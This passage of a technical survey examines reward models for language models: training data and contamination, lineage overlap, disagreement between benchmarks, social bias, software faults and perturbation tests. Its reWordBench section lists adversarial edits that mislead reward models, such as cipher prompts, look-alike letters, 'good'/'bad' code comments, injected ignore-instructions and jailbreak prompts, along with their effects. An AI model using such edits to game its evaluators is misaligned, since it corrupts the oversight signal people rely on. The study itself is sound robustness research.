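The second term is smallest when d is zero, regardless of the ratings, so this method pushes the predicted spread down and doesn't teach the model how uncertain it should be. That fits the team's results, in which the sampled version ranked answers better and the maximum-likelihood version estimated uncertainty better. The released model's RewardBench score comes from sampling.

Lou's team trained each version from two different reward models, so readers can separate the effect of the head from the effect of the starting model.

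| Training on HelpSteer2 | From FsfairX | From Skywork v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 92.5 |
| Ordinary regression head | 88.3 | 92.0 |
| Mean and spread, sampled | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| Mean and spread, maximum likelihood | 87.6 | 91.7 |

URM's training procedure raises FsfairX's score by 5.5 points, of which 3.9 come from an ordinary head and the new data and 1.6 from sampling. The same procedure raises Skywork's score by 0.4 points. The team notes that Skywork's developers had already trained on HelpSteer2. URM's high place on the leaderboard is therefore due far more to Skywork than to the uncertainty head.

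### The Skywork 80K dataset

Skywork's developers believed that most public preference datasets were too large and too noisy, so they collected about 378,000 pairs from public sources and kept 81,973 (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024, *Skywork-Reward*).

| Source | Pairs kept | Who wrote the answers | Who chose the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | Llama 3 and 3.1 models | ArmoRM |
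| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six language models | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight language models | People |

Magpie gave a chat model only the text that normally precedes a user's message, and the model generated the message. Llama models then wrote five answers to each message. ArmoRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair. Any bias ArmoRM has toward a particular style can pass into a model trained on these pairs.

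The Skywork team found signs of such a bias. ArmoRM often gave higher scores to answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model than to answers from the 70-billion-parameter models. The team attributed this to a fault in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 from the score of every pair from the smallest model and 0.05 from the score of every pair from one larger model. They then kept the top 30% of maths pairs, the top 30% of coding pairs and the top 10% of the rest. The adjustment changed which pairs entered the dataset, but not which answer ArmoRM favoured within each pair. Maths makes up half of the remaining Magpie pairs.

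The filter for WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, is more worrying for robustness. Training on all of the dataset's adversarial prompts damaged the model's general performance, so the team kept only the pairs that an earlier version of the reward model ranked correctly. The filtered data improved safety scores with little harm elsewhere, but the filter removed the adversarial examples that the earlier version got wrong.

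The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three datasets with the Bradley-Terry objective. It scored 86.9 on RewardBench with Preference 700K, 91.8 with all 378,000 pairs and 92.5 with the smaller final selection. On Chat Hard, the scores were 67.3, 84.5 and 87.3. Changing only the data therefore raised the RewardBench score by up to 5.6 points, while replacing the Llama model with the much larger Gemma-2-27B on the same data raised it by 0.8 to 1.3 points.

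The team later refined the dataset, and training on the refined versions raised the 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score to 95.5. They did not release the resulting models, partly because they could not tell whether the gain was real or came from overfitting to the benchmark.

### The overlap with RewardBench

While the Skywork team was writing its paper, RewardBench's maintainers reported that about 5,000 prompts in one Magpie set might also be in the benchmark. They suspected that Meta had trained Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which generated that set, on the same prompts. The Skywork team then searched for training prompts that share at least seven consecutive words with a RewardBench prompt.

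| Dataset | Matching training prompts | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Skywork 80K v0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork 80K v0.2 | 445 | 460 |

For v0.2, the team removed 4,957 pairs. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* describes the resulting benchmark score as decontaminated, but 460 RewardBench prompts still have a match in the training data. The remaining overlap probably has little effect on the scores, because removing every matching pair barely changed them.

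A matching prompt also reveals less than a leaked answer would. FsfairX and GRM were trained on the dataset with the most matches, and they have the lowest scores in the recipe table.

The score of Skywork's Llama model rose from 92.5 to 93.1 after cleaning, though it should have fallen if the overlap had inflated it. The team suggests that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences that conflict with those in RewardBench, but it did not test this. The 0.6-point rise is about one standard error, and retraining a model can shift its score a little even on identical data.

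Other papers give the higher figure only weak support. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) gives the same two scores but takes them from official reports. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* recalculated the v0.2 score from RewardBench's published category results and got 92.8, which would halve the gain.

The same change of dataset seems to have substantially lowered the model's score on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can assess content despite differences in style. Liu and colleagues report 71.8 for v0.1 and 64.7 for v0.2. This drop accounts for the whole fall in the model's average across their seven benchmarks, from 70.1 to 69.1. Without RM-Bench, both versions average 69.9.

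The 64.7 figure is doubtful. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), RM-Bench pairs each prompt with three chosen and three rejected answers, in concise, detailed, and detailed and formatted versions. The chosen answer is more elaborate than the rejected one in Easy comparisons, matches its style in Normal ones and is plainer in Hard ones. A model that scores elaborate answers higher should therefore do best on Easy. Skywork v0.2 is listed at 70.5 on Easy, 74.2 on Normal and 49.3 on Hard, while every other model in that table does better on Easy than on Normal.

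*RM-Bench* (2024) shows such a reversal for a few other models on one part of the benchmark, but other models trained on the v0.2 data don't show it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B on this data and measured 87.6 on Easy and 70.6 on Normal. Skywork's own Gemma-2-27B model lost only 0.9 points on RM-Bench when the team switched to the cleaned data.

If the Easy score were really 90.5, the average would be 71.3, almost the same as for v0.1. But the published average of 64.7 matches an Easy score of 70.5, so a typing error in one cell would not explain the drop. *Patterning in Practice* also reports 64.7, but takes the figure from Liu's table. Until somebody reruns the test, the drop is poor evidence that cleaning the data made the model more sensitive to style.

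### How many independent models there are

Liu and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench either descend from a Skywork-Reward model or were trained on very similar data. They took this as a sign that open reward models had stagnated since September 2024. Because of this overlap, a study of 20 leading models also provides much less evidence than a study of 20 unrelated models would.

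Suppose that a model's robustness score is the sum of a part that it shares with its whole lineage and a part of its own, and that the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance between models. The average of n models from one lineage is then only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

unrelated models. If ρ is 0.2, the 16 related models are worth 4 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth fewer than 2. Adding more descendants barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

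Nobody has measured ρ for robustness, but scores on ordinary benchmarks suggest that it isn't negligible. In Liu's comparison, FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias average 67.5, 67.4 and 67.1 across seven benchmarks, although their RewardBench scores differ by up to 5.7 points. Skywork v0.1 and v0.2, URM and the Llama-3.1 version of QRM all average between 69.1 and 70.1.

Related models can still perform very differently. On RMB, a benchmark of everyday tasks, FsfairX scores 70.2 and OffsetBias 57.8. A perturbation test could also show large differences between related models.

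Closely related models can even be useful if researchers choose them deliberately. FsfairX, ArmoRM and the Llama-3 version of QRM have identical networks below their output heads, so an edit changes their hidden states in the same way. If their rankings then change differently, the heads must be the cause.

Matching results from related models can be mistaken for independent confirmation. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* examines five models in depth and warns that they are not statistically independent, since three of them (Skywork, INF-ORM and ArmoRM) start from Llama-3 or Llama-3.1, and INF-ORM's data comes from Skywork's. ArmoRM labelled most of Skywork's data, so all three are also related through their training data.

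### Where Qwen fits in

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* found that about half of the top 30 RewardBench entries in December 2024 started from a Llama-3.x model. Llama also influences Qwen and Gemma models trained on Skywork 80K, because in nearly three quarters of that dataset's pairs, Llama models generated the text and a reward model built on Llama ranked it.

This applies in part to Skywork-Reward-V2, the series with the best-known Qwen reward models. Its developers used Skywork 80K v0.2 as the seed for a much larger dataset, SynPref-40M, and later drew on Preference 700K. People and language models rechecked many of the labels, which should have weakened ArmoRM's influence. The four Qwen3 models in the series range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and, from smallest to largest, score 85.2, 90.3, 93.4 and 93.7 on RewardBench.

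Liu's comparison contains few other Qwen-based models, and most are of a different type. BTRM-Qwen2-7B, a Bradley-Terry model, scores 83.6. RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B, a generative reward model, scores 92.9, two points higher than a related model that starts from a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek's model (90.9).

Whether Llama-based or Qwen-based reward models score higher on RewardBench 2 depends on the series. In LMUnit, a series of generative reward models that check answers against written criteria, the model based on Qwen2.5-72B scores 82.1 and the one based on Llama-3.1-70B scores 80.5. In Skywork-Reward-V2, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model leads its Qwen3 counterpart by about six points.

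## Where benchmark rankings disagree

Liu and colleagues list complete scores for 24 reward models that predate their Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and 14 of these score above 90 on RewardBench. Newer benchmarks rank the same models differently. These benchmarks also differ from RewardBench in where their prompts come from, how many answers a model must compare, and who or what decides which answer is better.

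### How the newer benchmarks are built

Newer benchmarks include RM-Bench, RewardBench 2, preference proxy evaluations (PPE) and RMB. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE, which has two parts, Preference and Correctness. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is built from everyday tasks.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Answers per prompt | What decides which answer is better |
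|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985, from 23 existing sources | 2 | A checkable flaw in the rejected answer |
| RM-Bench | 1,327, from existing benchmarks | 3 versions of a good answer and 3 of a bad one | Human checks, unit tests and known solutions |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865, about 70% of them unpublished questions from chatbot users | Usually 4, one of them correct | Programs, people or language models, depending on the domain |
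| PPE Preference | 16,038, from users of the voting site Chatbot Arena | 2 | One user's vote |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555, from five existing benchmarks | 32 from the same language model | Automatic checks |
| RMB | 49 kinds of real-world task | 2, or a longer list | GPT-4's ratings, with human verification |

If a strong language model writes a benchmark's better answers and a weak one writes the worse answers, a reward model can score well by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* mostly avoids this by using GPT-4o to write both. For chat questions, its developers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled several answers to each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The exception is harmful requests, for which an uncensored Llama model wrote the unsafe answers.

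GPT-4o also produced the three styles. It removed the formatting from its original answer to make the detailed version, then summarised that to make the concise one. In chat, a correct answer averages 40 tokens in the concise version and 423 in the formatted one. Comparing every good version with every bad version gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| Good answer | Bad answer: concise | Bad answer: detailed | Bad answer: detailed and formatted |
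|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The answers are not perfectly matched in length. Detailed chat answers average 406 tokens when wrong and 351 when right, so a preference for length lowers accuracy somewhat even on Normal.

A relative of the URM model described earlier, for example, gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. Adding a clause to the end of the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, a change about 19 times as large as the drop caused by the error.

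In RewardBench 2, a model must usually score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. Malik and colleagues report that leading models score 20 or more points lower on it than on RewardBench. The format explains part of the drop. If a model wins 93% of pairwise comparisons and the three comparisons are independent, it wins all three about 80% of the time (0.93³). The comparisons share the same correct answer, so the true figure would be somewhat higher, but scores would still drop considerably even if the material were equally difficult. Some of the material is clearly harder. When prompts include a precise constraint, such as avoiding the letter u, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B picks the right answer only 41.9% of the time.

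PPE Correctness contains mistakes that language models made without being asked to. For each problem, one model wrote 32 answers, and Frick's team discarded problems where nearly all were right or nearly all wrong. Length is a poor guide to which answer is correct, since a baseline that judges answers by length is right in 46% of pairs overall and 31% in the coding test. On PPE Preference, disagreement between users limits accuracy, as it did in older tests on held-out human preferences.

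RMB tests both helpfulness and harmlessness. In its best-of-n part, a model must rank the best answer above every alternative, according to *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025).

### High scores and a preference for style

RM-Bench shows the sharpest contrasts among the earlier models. The last column below estimates how much each model favours elaborate answers. It applies the earlier shortcut formula for the typeset box, with average quality q in place of 1 and a bonus w for the more elaborate answer:

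Easy = Φ(q + w), Normal = Φ(q), Hard = Φ(q − w)

w = [Φ⁻¹(Easy) − Φ⁻¹(Hard)] / 2

| Model | RewardBench | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style bonus w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 0.66 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9 | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 0.74 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 90.4 | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 0.36 |
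| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 | 0.41 |

The estimate is rough because it treats each accuracy as a single bell curve, but it predicts all six Normal scores to within three points. By this measure, the three models with the highest RewardBench scores favour elaborate answers far more than the other three. When the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, two of those three choose it more than half the time. RewardBench and Hard scores have a correlation of −0.75 across the eight earlier models for which Liu's tables give both. The exact figure means little because there are only eight models and Liu's team did not choose them at random.

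The smaller bonuses of ArmoRM and OffsetBias fit ArmoRM's verbosity correction and the well-written wrong answers in OffsetBias's training data.

RM-Bench's average hides this difference because a preference for elaborate answers raises the Easy score and lowers the Hard score. Nemotron and InternLM2-20B average 72.2 and 72.1, but their Hard scores differ by 15 points. Liu's text reports a 36-point gap between INF-ORM's Normal and Hard scores, but the paper's table shows a gap of 26.

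Neither the base model nor the data alone seems to determine the Hard score. INF-ORM and Nemotron both start from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but their Hard scores differ by 6.2 points. INF-ORM and the Skywork Gemma model were trained on the same preference pairs, but their Hard scores differ by 11.9 points. The training objective also differs in both comparisons, and model size differs in the second, so neither gap measures the effect of a single choice.

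### RewardBench gains that do not carry over

Liu and colleagues compared the RewardBench scores of 31 leading open models with their averages on newer benchmarks. They found that as RewardBench scores rise from about 80 to above 90, the averages may rise, fall or barely change. The paper mentions seven newer benchmarks, but its full table has six columns for them: RewardBench 2, the two parts of PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which gives one correct and one incorrect answer to each of its difficult questions. ArmoRM scores 5.7 points higher than FsfairX on RewardBench but averages 1.1 points lower across those six columns.

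For the 24 earlier models, the scores in that table give these correlations with RewardBench:

| Newer benchmark | Correlation with RewardBench |
|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.87 |
| PPE Correctness | 0.49 |
| JudgeBench | 0.42 |
| RM-Bench | 0.39 |
| RMB | 0.05 |
| PPE Preference | −0.03 |

With 24 models, a correlation of 0.39 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.7, and the true uncertainty is larger because many of the models share lineages. Removing QRM-Gemma-2-27B alone raises the last two correlations to 0.19 and 0.17. Only one of the 24 models, BTRM-Qwen2-7B, is built on Qwen, so these figures cannot show whether RewardBench is more misleading for Llama-3 models or for Qwen models.

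Among the 24 models Liu compares, Starling-RM-34B has the lowest *RewardBench* score, 80.8, but the highest RMB score, 72.0. It was the top model in the Allen Institute for AI's launch announcement for RewardBench.

Four models within 1.2 points of one another on RewardBench show the same problem at the top:

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | JudgeBench |
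|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 70.2 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 76.7 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 61.9 | 63.6 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9 | 76.7 | 72.2 | 64.9 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 65.8 |

RewardBench 2 is much harder, but it does not separate them either. The other five benchmarks do, and INF-ORM leads or ties for the lead on all five. QRM-Gemma agrees with Chatbot Arena users barely more often than chance.

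In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested reward models without using rankings. They froze each model and trained a small classifier on its hidden state to predict labels for six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. In the easier version of the test, Eurus-RM-7B averaged 78.4% and QRM-Llama-3.1-8B-v2 averaged 77.9%, although QRM is almost ten points ahead on RewardBench. The test measures what information the hidden state contains. The layer that produces the score may not use all of it, so a model can do well on this test and still rank answers badly.

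### Social bias

RewardBench scores are also an inconsistent guide to social bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* examines five models with RewardBench scores from 83.2 to 95.0: INF-ORM, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, ArmoRM, InternLM2-7B-Reward and Eurus-RM-7B. All five do much better than chance on three tests with agreed answers, scoring 84% to 92% on 1,183 safety pairs, 88% to 95% on 1,000 pairs of moral and immoral actions, and 70% to 75% on 24,920 pairs about ethics. INF-ORM has the highest RewardBench score but is not the best on any of the three tests, while Eurus, which has the lowest, is the best on moral actions.

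The study tests for stereotypes with 2,123 pairs from the StereoSet dataset. Each pair has a short context and two possible next sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Skywork prefers the contradicting sentence in 49% of pairs, close to an even split, because its preferences in different categories nearly cancel. The figure is 36% for gender, 42% for professions, 57% for race and 60% for religion. All five models lean towards gender stereotypes, though InternLM2-7B's lean is within sampling error.

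Winogender, a second gender test, has 240 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a person is "he" or "she". ArmoRM picks the female version in 51% of pairs, the most balanced result of the five models, yet it has the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet. Skywork picks the female version in only 27% of pairs.

The study also calculated rank correlations with RewardBench across a wider pool of 24 models, 11 of which were DPO models.

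| Measure | Rank correlation with RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on safety, moral actions and ethics | 0.80 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 (not significant) |

The correlations for race and religion come from differences between model families. When the study compared models only with others of the same family, the correlations fell to −0.06 and −0.01. A developer who chose the higher-ranked of two Llama models would therefore have no reason to expect less racial bias. The families also differ in age and training data, so the base model may not be what causes the differences between them.

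Avoiding stereotypes can also make a model less sensitive to context. OffsetBias avoids racial and religious stereotypes more than any other model with a RewardBench score above 84. But in 69% of pairs, it preferred an irrelevant sentence to a stereotypical one that fitted the context. Four of the five main models preferred the relevant sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs.

### Software faults that change scores

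Some disagreements between rankings may come from the software that runs the models. Interconnects published the RewardBench maintainers' account of such faults at a time when most open reward models dated from 2023 or 2024. A user had found that one model's accuracy was 42.9%, 47.6% or 48.0%, depending on whether the software processed one, two or three texts at once. The maintainers traced problems of this kind to several causes:

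- **Padding.** Texts processed together must have the same length, so the software adds filler tokens to the shorter ones. If it then misjudges where the text ends, it reads the score at the wrong token.
- **Truncation.** When the software shortened long texts, it sometimes cut off the token that marks the end.
- **Numerical precision.** Most models run with 16-bit numbers, and rounding errors depend on how the texts are grouped. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the variation but did not remove it.
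- **Chat templates.** Each chat model expects special markers around the question and the answer. Using the wrong template changed the scores and made them vary more.

One model based on DeBERTa, an older network, gave five identical copies of a text scores ranging from −2.74 to −1.98. Scoring five texts at a time instead of one changed the accuracy of the model in the user's report by 4.6 points. After the maintainers turned off truncation and moved the padding to the left, the largest difference between any two batch sizes was 1.4 points. They concluded that most results had an unavoidable error of 1% to 3%, which is as large as the gaps between the leading models on RewardBench.

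Reward model decisions still depend on batch size and prompt wording. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, changing only the batch size altered up to 4.3% of decisions on StereoSet and between 2% and 20% on Winogender, where margins are often tiny. Prompt wording had a much larger effect. INF-ORM chose the morally acceptable action in 39.4% of properly matched pairs when the prompt was a fixed question about whether an action was acceptable, and in 99.6% when the prompt asked for a description of an acceptable action. Chat templates also differ between model families, and Llama-3.1's adds a default system message, so differences between Llama and Qwen reward models may partly reflect their templates.

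A software fault in running Gemma-2-27B, the base model of QRM-Gemma, might explain QRM-Gemma's poor results. The same fault could also explain puzzling scores from two other reward models built on that base, though this is conjecture. Frick and colleagues measured 56% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on PPE Correctness, while Liu's team measured 60.1%, even though the two papers' scores for the other reward models they share are within about a point of each other. The v0.2 version of that model scores 64.9% on the moral-action pairs, while its much smaller Llama counterpart scores 91.3%.

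### What a low score still indicates

RewardBench is still informative across a wide range of scores. Liu and colleagues found a positive relationship overall, and for the 24 earlier models, the correlation between RewardBench and the average of the six newer tests is 0.68. Seven of the nine models scoring above 93 on RewardBench average more than 64.6 on the newer tests, but none of the six scoring below 85 does. A developer could reasonably have used RewardBench to discard weak candidates.

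RewardBench 2, which comes from largely the same team as RewardBench, accounts for much of this relationship. It has the widest spread of scores, so it strongly influences the average, and without it the correlation falls to 0.31. Malik and colleagues found that the two versions agree less closely on other developers' models than on the ones they trained themselves. They suggest that outside developers may have tuned their models to the first version.

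Among the 14 models above 90, the correlation between RewardBench and the six-column average is 0.45. A weaker correlation is expected here even if the relationship is the same at the top, because these models' scores vary so little. If r is the correlation over the full range and u is the ratio of the narrow range's standard deviation to the full one's, the expected correlation is

r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

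With r = 0.68 and u = 0.32, the expected correlation is 0.29. The observed correlation of 0.45 is no lower, so these data do not show that the relationship no longer holds among high-scoring models, only that a difference of a point or two predicts very little.

With new training data, a model can also do well on the newer tests despite a low RewardBench score. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, built on Qwen3-0.6B, scores only 85.2 on RewardBench but averages 68.6 on the newer tests, higher than every earlier model except INF-ORM.

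RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, can still separate strong models. Stanford's database of item-level results for the benchmark listed it as not saturated in August 2026. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score in the benchmark paper's table, at 84.1. The general chat models in that table, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5, date from 2025. Their developers have since released stronger models, so the table is a poor guide to how well current chat models judge answers.

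## Perturbation tests of released reward models

A perturbation test compares a reward model's scores before and after an edit to the text. Two studies have run such tests on many released models. One, reWordBench, counts how often a model still ranks the better answer first after the edit, and the other, *Reward Auditor*, measures how far the model's confidence falls. Both found large differences between models built on Llama-3.

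### Rankings before and after an edit

Wu and colleagues made reWordBench by applying 28 edits to the pairs in RewardBench.

| Group | Edits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 9 | Ten quotation marks on each side of the text; a made-up Twitter name; the chosen answer pasted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it; the prompt written in a cipher |
| Naturalistic | 10 | A paraphrase by Llama-3-70B; five rounds of translation into Spanish and back; conversion to speech and back; typing errors; letters from other alphabets that look the same |
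| Targeted at one subject | 9 | Comments added to code; answer formats swapped in maths; "jailbreak" prompts that press for a harmful answer |

The accuracy drop for each edit is accuracy on the original pairs minus accuracy on the edited pairs. The team counted only the pairs that the edit applies to and weighted them equally. A model's starting accuracy therefore varies from edit to edit and differs from its published RewardBench score.

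reWordBench tests seven classifiers and three generative reward models. The classifiers are the newest model of each series among the ten highest-ranked classifiers on the RewardBench leaderboard of 2 December 2024. Five are built on Llama-3.x: two GRM models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, URM and QRM. The other two are built on InternLM2 and Gemma 2. The three generative models were the only publicly available ones in the generative top ten, and all are built on Llama-3.1. None of the ten models is built on Qwen, so reWordBench cannot compare Llama-3 and Qwen reward models.

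The table gives the accuracy of six of the classifiers, in per cent, before and after eight of the edits.

| Edit | GRM (Llama-3 8B) | Skywork v0.2 (Llama) | URM | QRM | InternLM2-20B | Skywork v0.2 (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 90 → 82 | 91 → 87 | 85 → 84 | 75 → 81 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 66 |
| Speech and back | 90 → 71 | 91 → 77 | 85 → 72 | 75 → 72 | 88 → 75 | 83 → 71 |
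| Look-alike letters | 90 → 51 | 90 → 59 | 84 → 60 | 75 → 55 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 |
| Chosen answer above the prompt | 92 → 58 | 91 → 82 | 87 → 44 | 71 → 68 | 92 → 83 | 79 → 64 |
| Prompt in cipher (Rot-13) | 92 → 28 | 91 → 66 | 87 → 65 | 71 → 66 | 92 → 68 | 79 → 60 |
| Maths formats swapped | 91 → 86 | 95 → 73 | 98 → 91 | 55 → 53 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 |
| "Bad" and "good" comments in code | 96 → 32 | 93 → 22 | 86 → 15 | 70 → 18 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 |
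| Third jailbreak prompt | 89 → 39 | 91 → 87 | 87 → 81 | 82 → 78 | 87 → 47 | 93 → 85 |

Skywork's Llama model falls from above 95% to 73% on the maths pairs when the typeset box and the "Answer" heading swap places. InternLM2-20B gains a point from the same swap, so a model can do well on the original pairs without relying on the box.

In the code test, the team wrote "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the faulty one. As a control, they also wrote "# bad" after every line of both programs. Skywork's Llama model stayed at 93% in the control but fell to 22% with the contrasting comments, so the drop was caused by the words "good" and "bad" rather than by the presence of extra comments.

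Models built on the same Llama release can respond very differently to jailbreak prompts. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B and Meta's Self-taught-evaluator, both generative models built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, were right on more than 90% of the safety pairs. With the second jailbreak prompt, the Skywork model still scored 89%, while Meta's fell to 8%. Because the two models share the same size and Llama release, later training probably accounts for most of the gap.

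The classifier that was most accurate before editing lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits. A change of a fraction of a point can cause this, because three of the seven classifiers start at 92% on the full set of pairs.

The table's columns for QRM and the Gemma model need caution. Both models were among the ten top classifiers on the leaderboard, and the Gemma model's published score is 94.3, but on the unedited pairs Wu's team measured only 71% for QRM and 79% for the Gemma model. Different averaging cannot explain gaps this wide, but a fault in the software that ran the models might, as with the Gemma-based scores discussed earlier. QRM's small drops are poor evidence of robustness, since a model that starts at 55% on maths has little accuracy to lose.

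### Testing for a fall in confidence

*Reward Auditor*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether an edit lowers a model's confidence systematically. The procedure has five steps:

1. Apply one edit to every pair in a dataset. Five edits change the prompt: quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, a meaningless username, a meaningless web link, and typing errors. Five change the answers: synonyms, a longer version, a longer version with headings and lists, a translation, and a translation that is also longer and formatted.
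2. For each pair, compute the model's confidence, σ(m), before and after the edit. The difference *d* is the confidence before minus the confidence after, so a positive *d* is a fall.
3. Divide the mean of *d* by its standard deviation. This is the effect size.
4. Test whether chance could explain the fall, by flipping signs at random.
5. Adjust for having run several tests.

The fourth step relies on the fact that, if the edit has no systematic effect, a fall of 0.20 on some pair is as likely as a rise of 0.20, so reversing the signs of some differences should give an equally plausible dataset. Suppose four pairs have differences of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and −0.03. The mean is 0.08 and the effect size is 0.83. There are 16 ways to assign the signs, and only the observed one and the one with all signs positive give a mean of 0.08 or more. The p-value is therefore 2/16, or 0.125, so four pairs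 are too few to rule out chance even with a large effect.

Real datasets have far too many sign patterns to list. The program draws B random patterns, counts the number c whose test statistic is at least as large as the observed one, and computes

p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

The statistic is the effect size multiplied by the square root of the number of pairs. The test does not require the differences to be normally distributed, and often they aren't.

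The last step is needed because a model that no edit affects would still fail about one test in 20 at the usual threshold of 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard remedy, finds the largest k for which at least k of the ten p-values are no greater than 0.05 · k/10, and counts the p-values within that limit as significant. *Reward Auditor* also divides each threshold by the estimated probability that the edit has no effect, which loosens the threshold for whichever group, prompt edits or answer edits, seems to contain more real effects.

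A user can also set a tolerance, so that a model fails only if its drop is both significant and larger than the tolerance. The results below use significance alone.

### The spread within the Llama-3 family

*Reward Auditor* tests 26 models on the chat, maths, code and safety parts of RM-Bench. Its text reports that 21 models fail in chat, but its table shows at least one significant fall for 22. Translating the answers did the most harm, with a significant fall in all 22, followed by synonyms, with a significant fall in 20. A meaningless web link after the prompt affected 13 models, and quotation marks affected only two.

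The next table shows the number of significant falls for six Llama-3 models and two others. RM-Bench has five subsets here because it separates safety prompts that a model should answer from those it should refuse. The last column comes from a separate test on RewardBench's chat pairs.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | RM-Bench chat (of 10) | All RM-Bench subsets (of 50) | RewardBench chat (of 10) |
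|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 92.9 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 90.4 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 84.7 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 6 | 15 | 5 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 6 | 20 | 9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (v0.1) | 92.5 | 8 | 16 | 5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 80.8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

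URM and the two Skywork Llama models score within 0.6 points of one another on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench chat they degrade on two, six and eight of the ten edits. Three GRM models, also built on Llama-3, degrade on six, seven and seven. A developer choosing by RewardBench score would see almost none of these differences in robustness.

URM's advantage is largely confined to one set of chat questions. Over all 50 tests, URM fails 11 times and the two Skywork models fail 15 and 16 times. On RewardBench's chat pairs, each of the three fails five times. All three pass every maths and code test, and they fail eight or nine of the 20 safety tests.

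Starling-RM-34B passes the tests for every chat edit on both datasets despite its low RewardBench score. Its largest effect size in RM-Bench chat is 0.09, so it passes comfortably there. But it scored below chance on the adversarial Chat Hard pairs described earlier, so its stability doesn't show that it can pick the better response. It also fails six of the 20 safety tests.

### Parents and descendants

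The lineages of the Llama-3 models help locate the cause of the differences. ArmoRM and URM-LLaMa-3-8B descend from FsfairX, and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B descends from Skywork v0.1. The table shows effect sizes in RM-Bench chat for three prompt edits.

| Edit | FsfairX | ArmoRM | URM-LLaMa-3 | Skywork v0.1 | URM-LLaMa-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless username | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
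| Meaningless web link | 0.47 | −0.17 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Typing errors | 0.20 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.31 | −0.06 |

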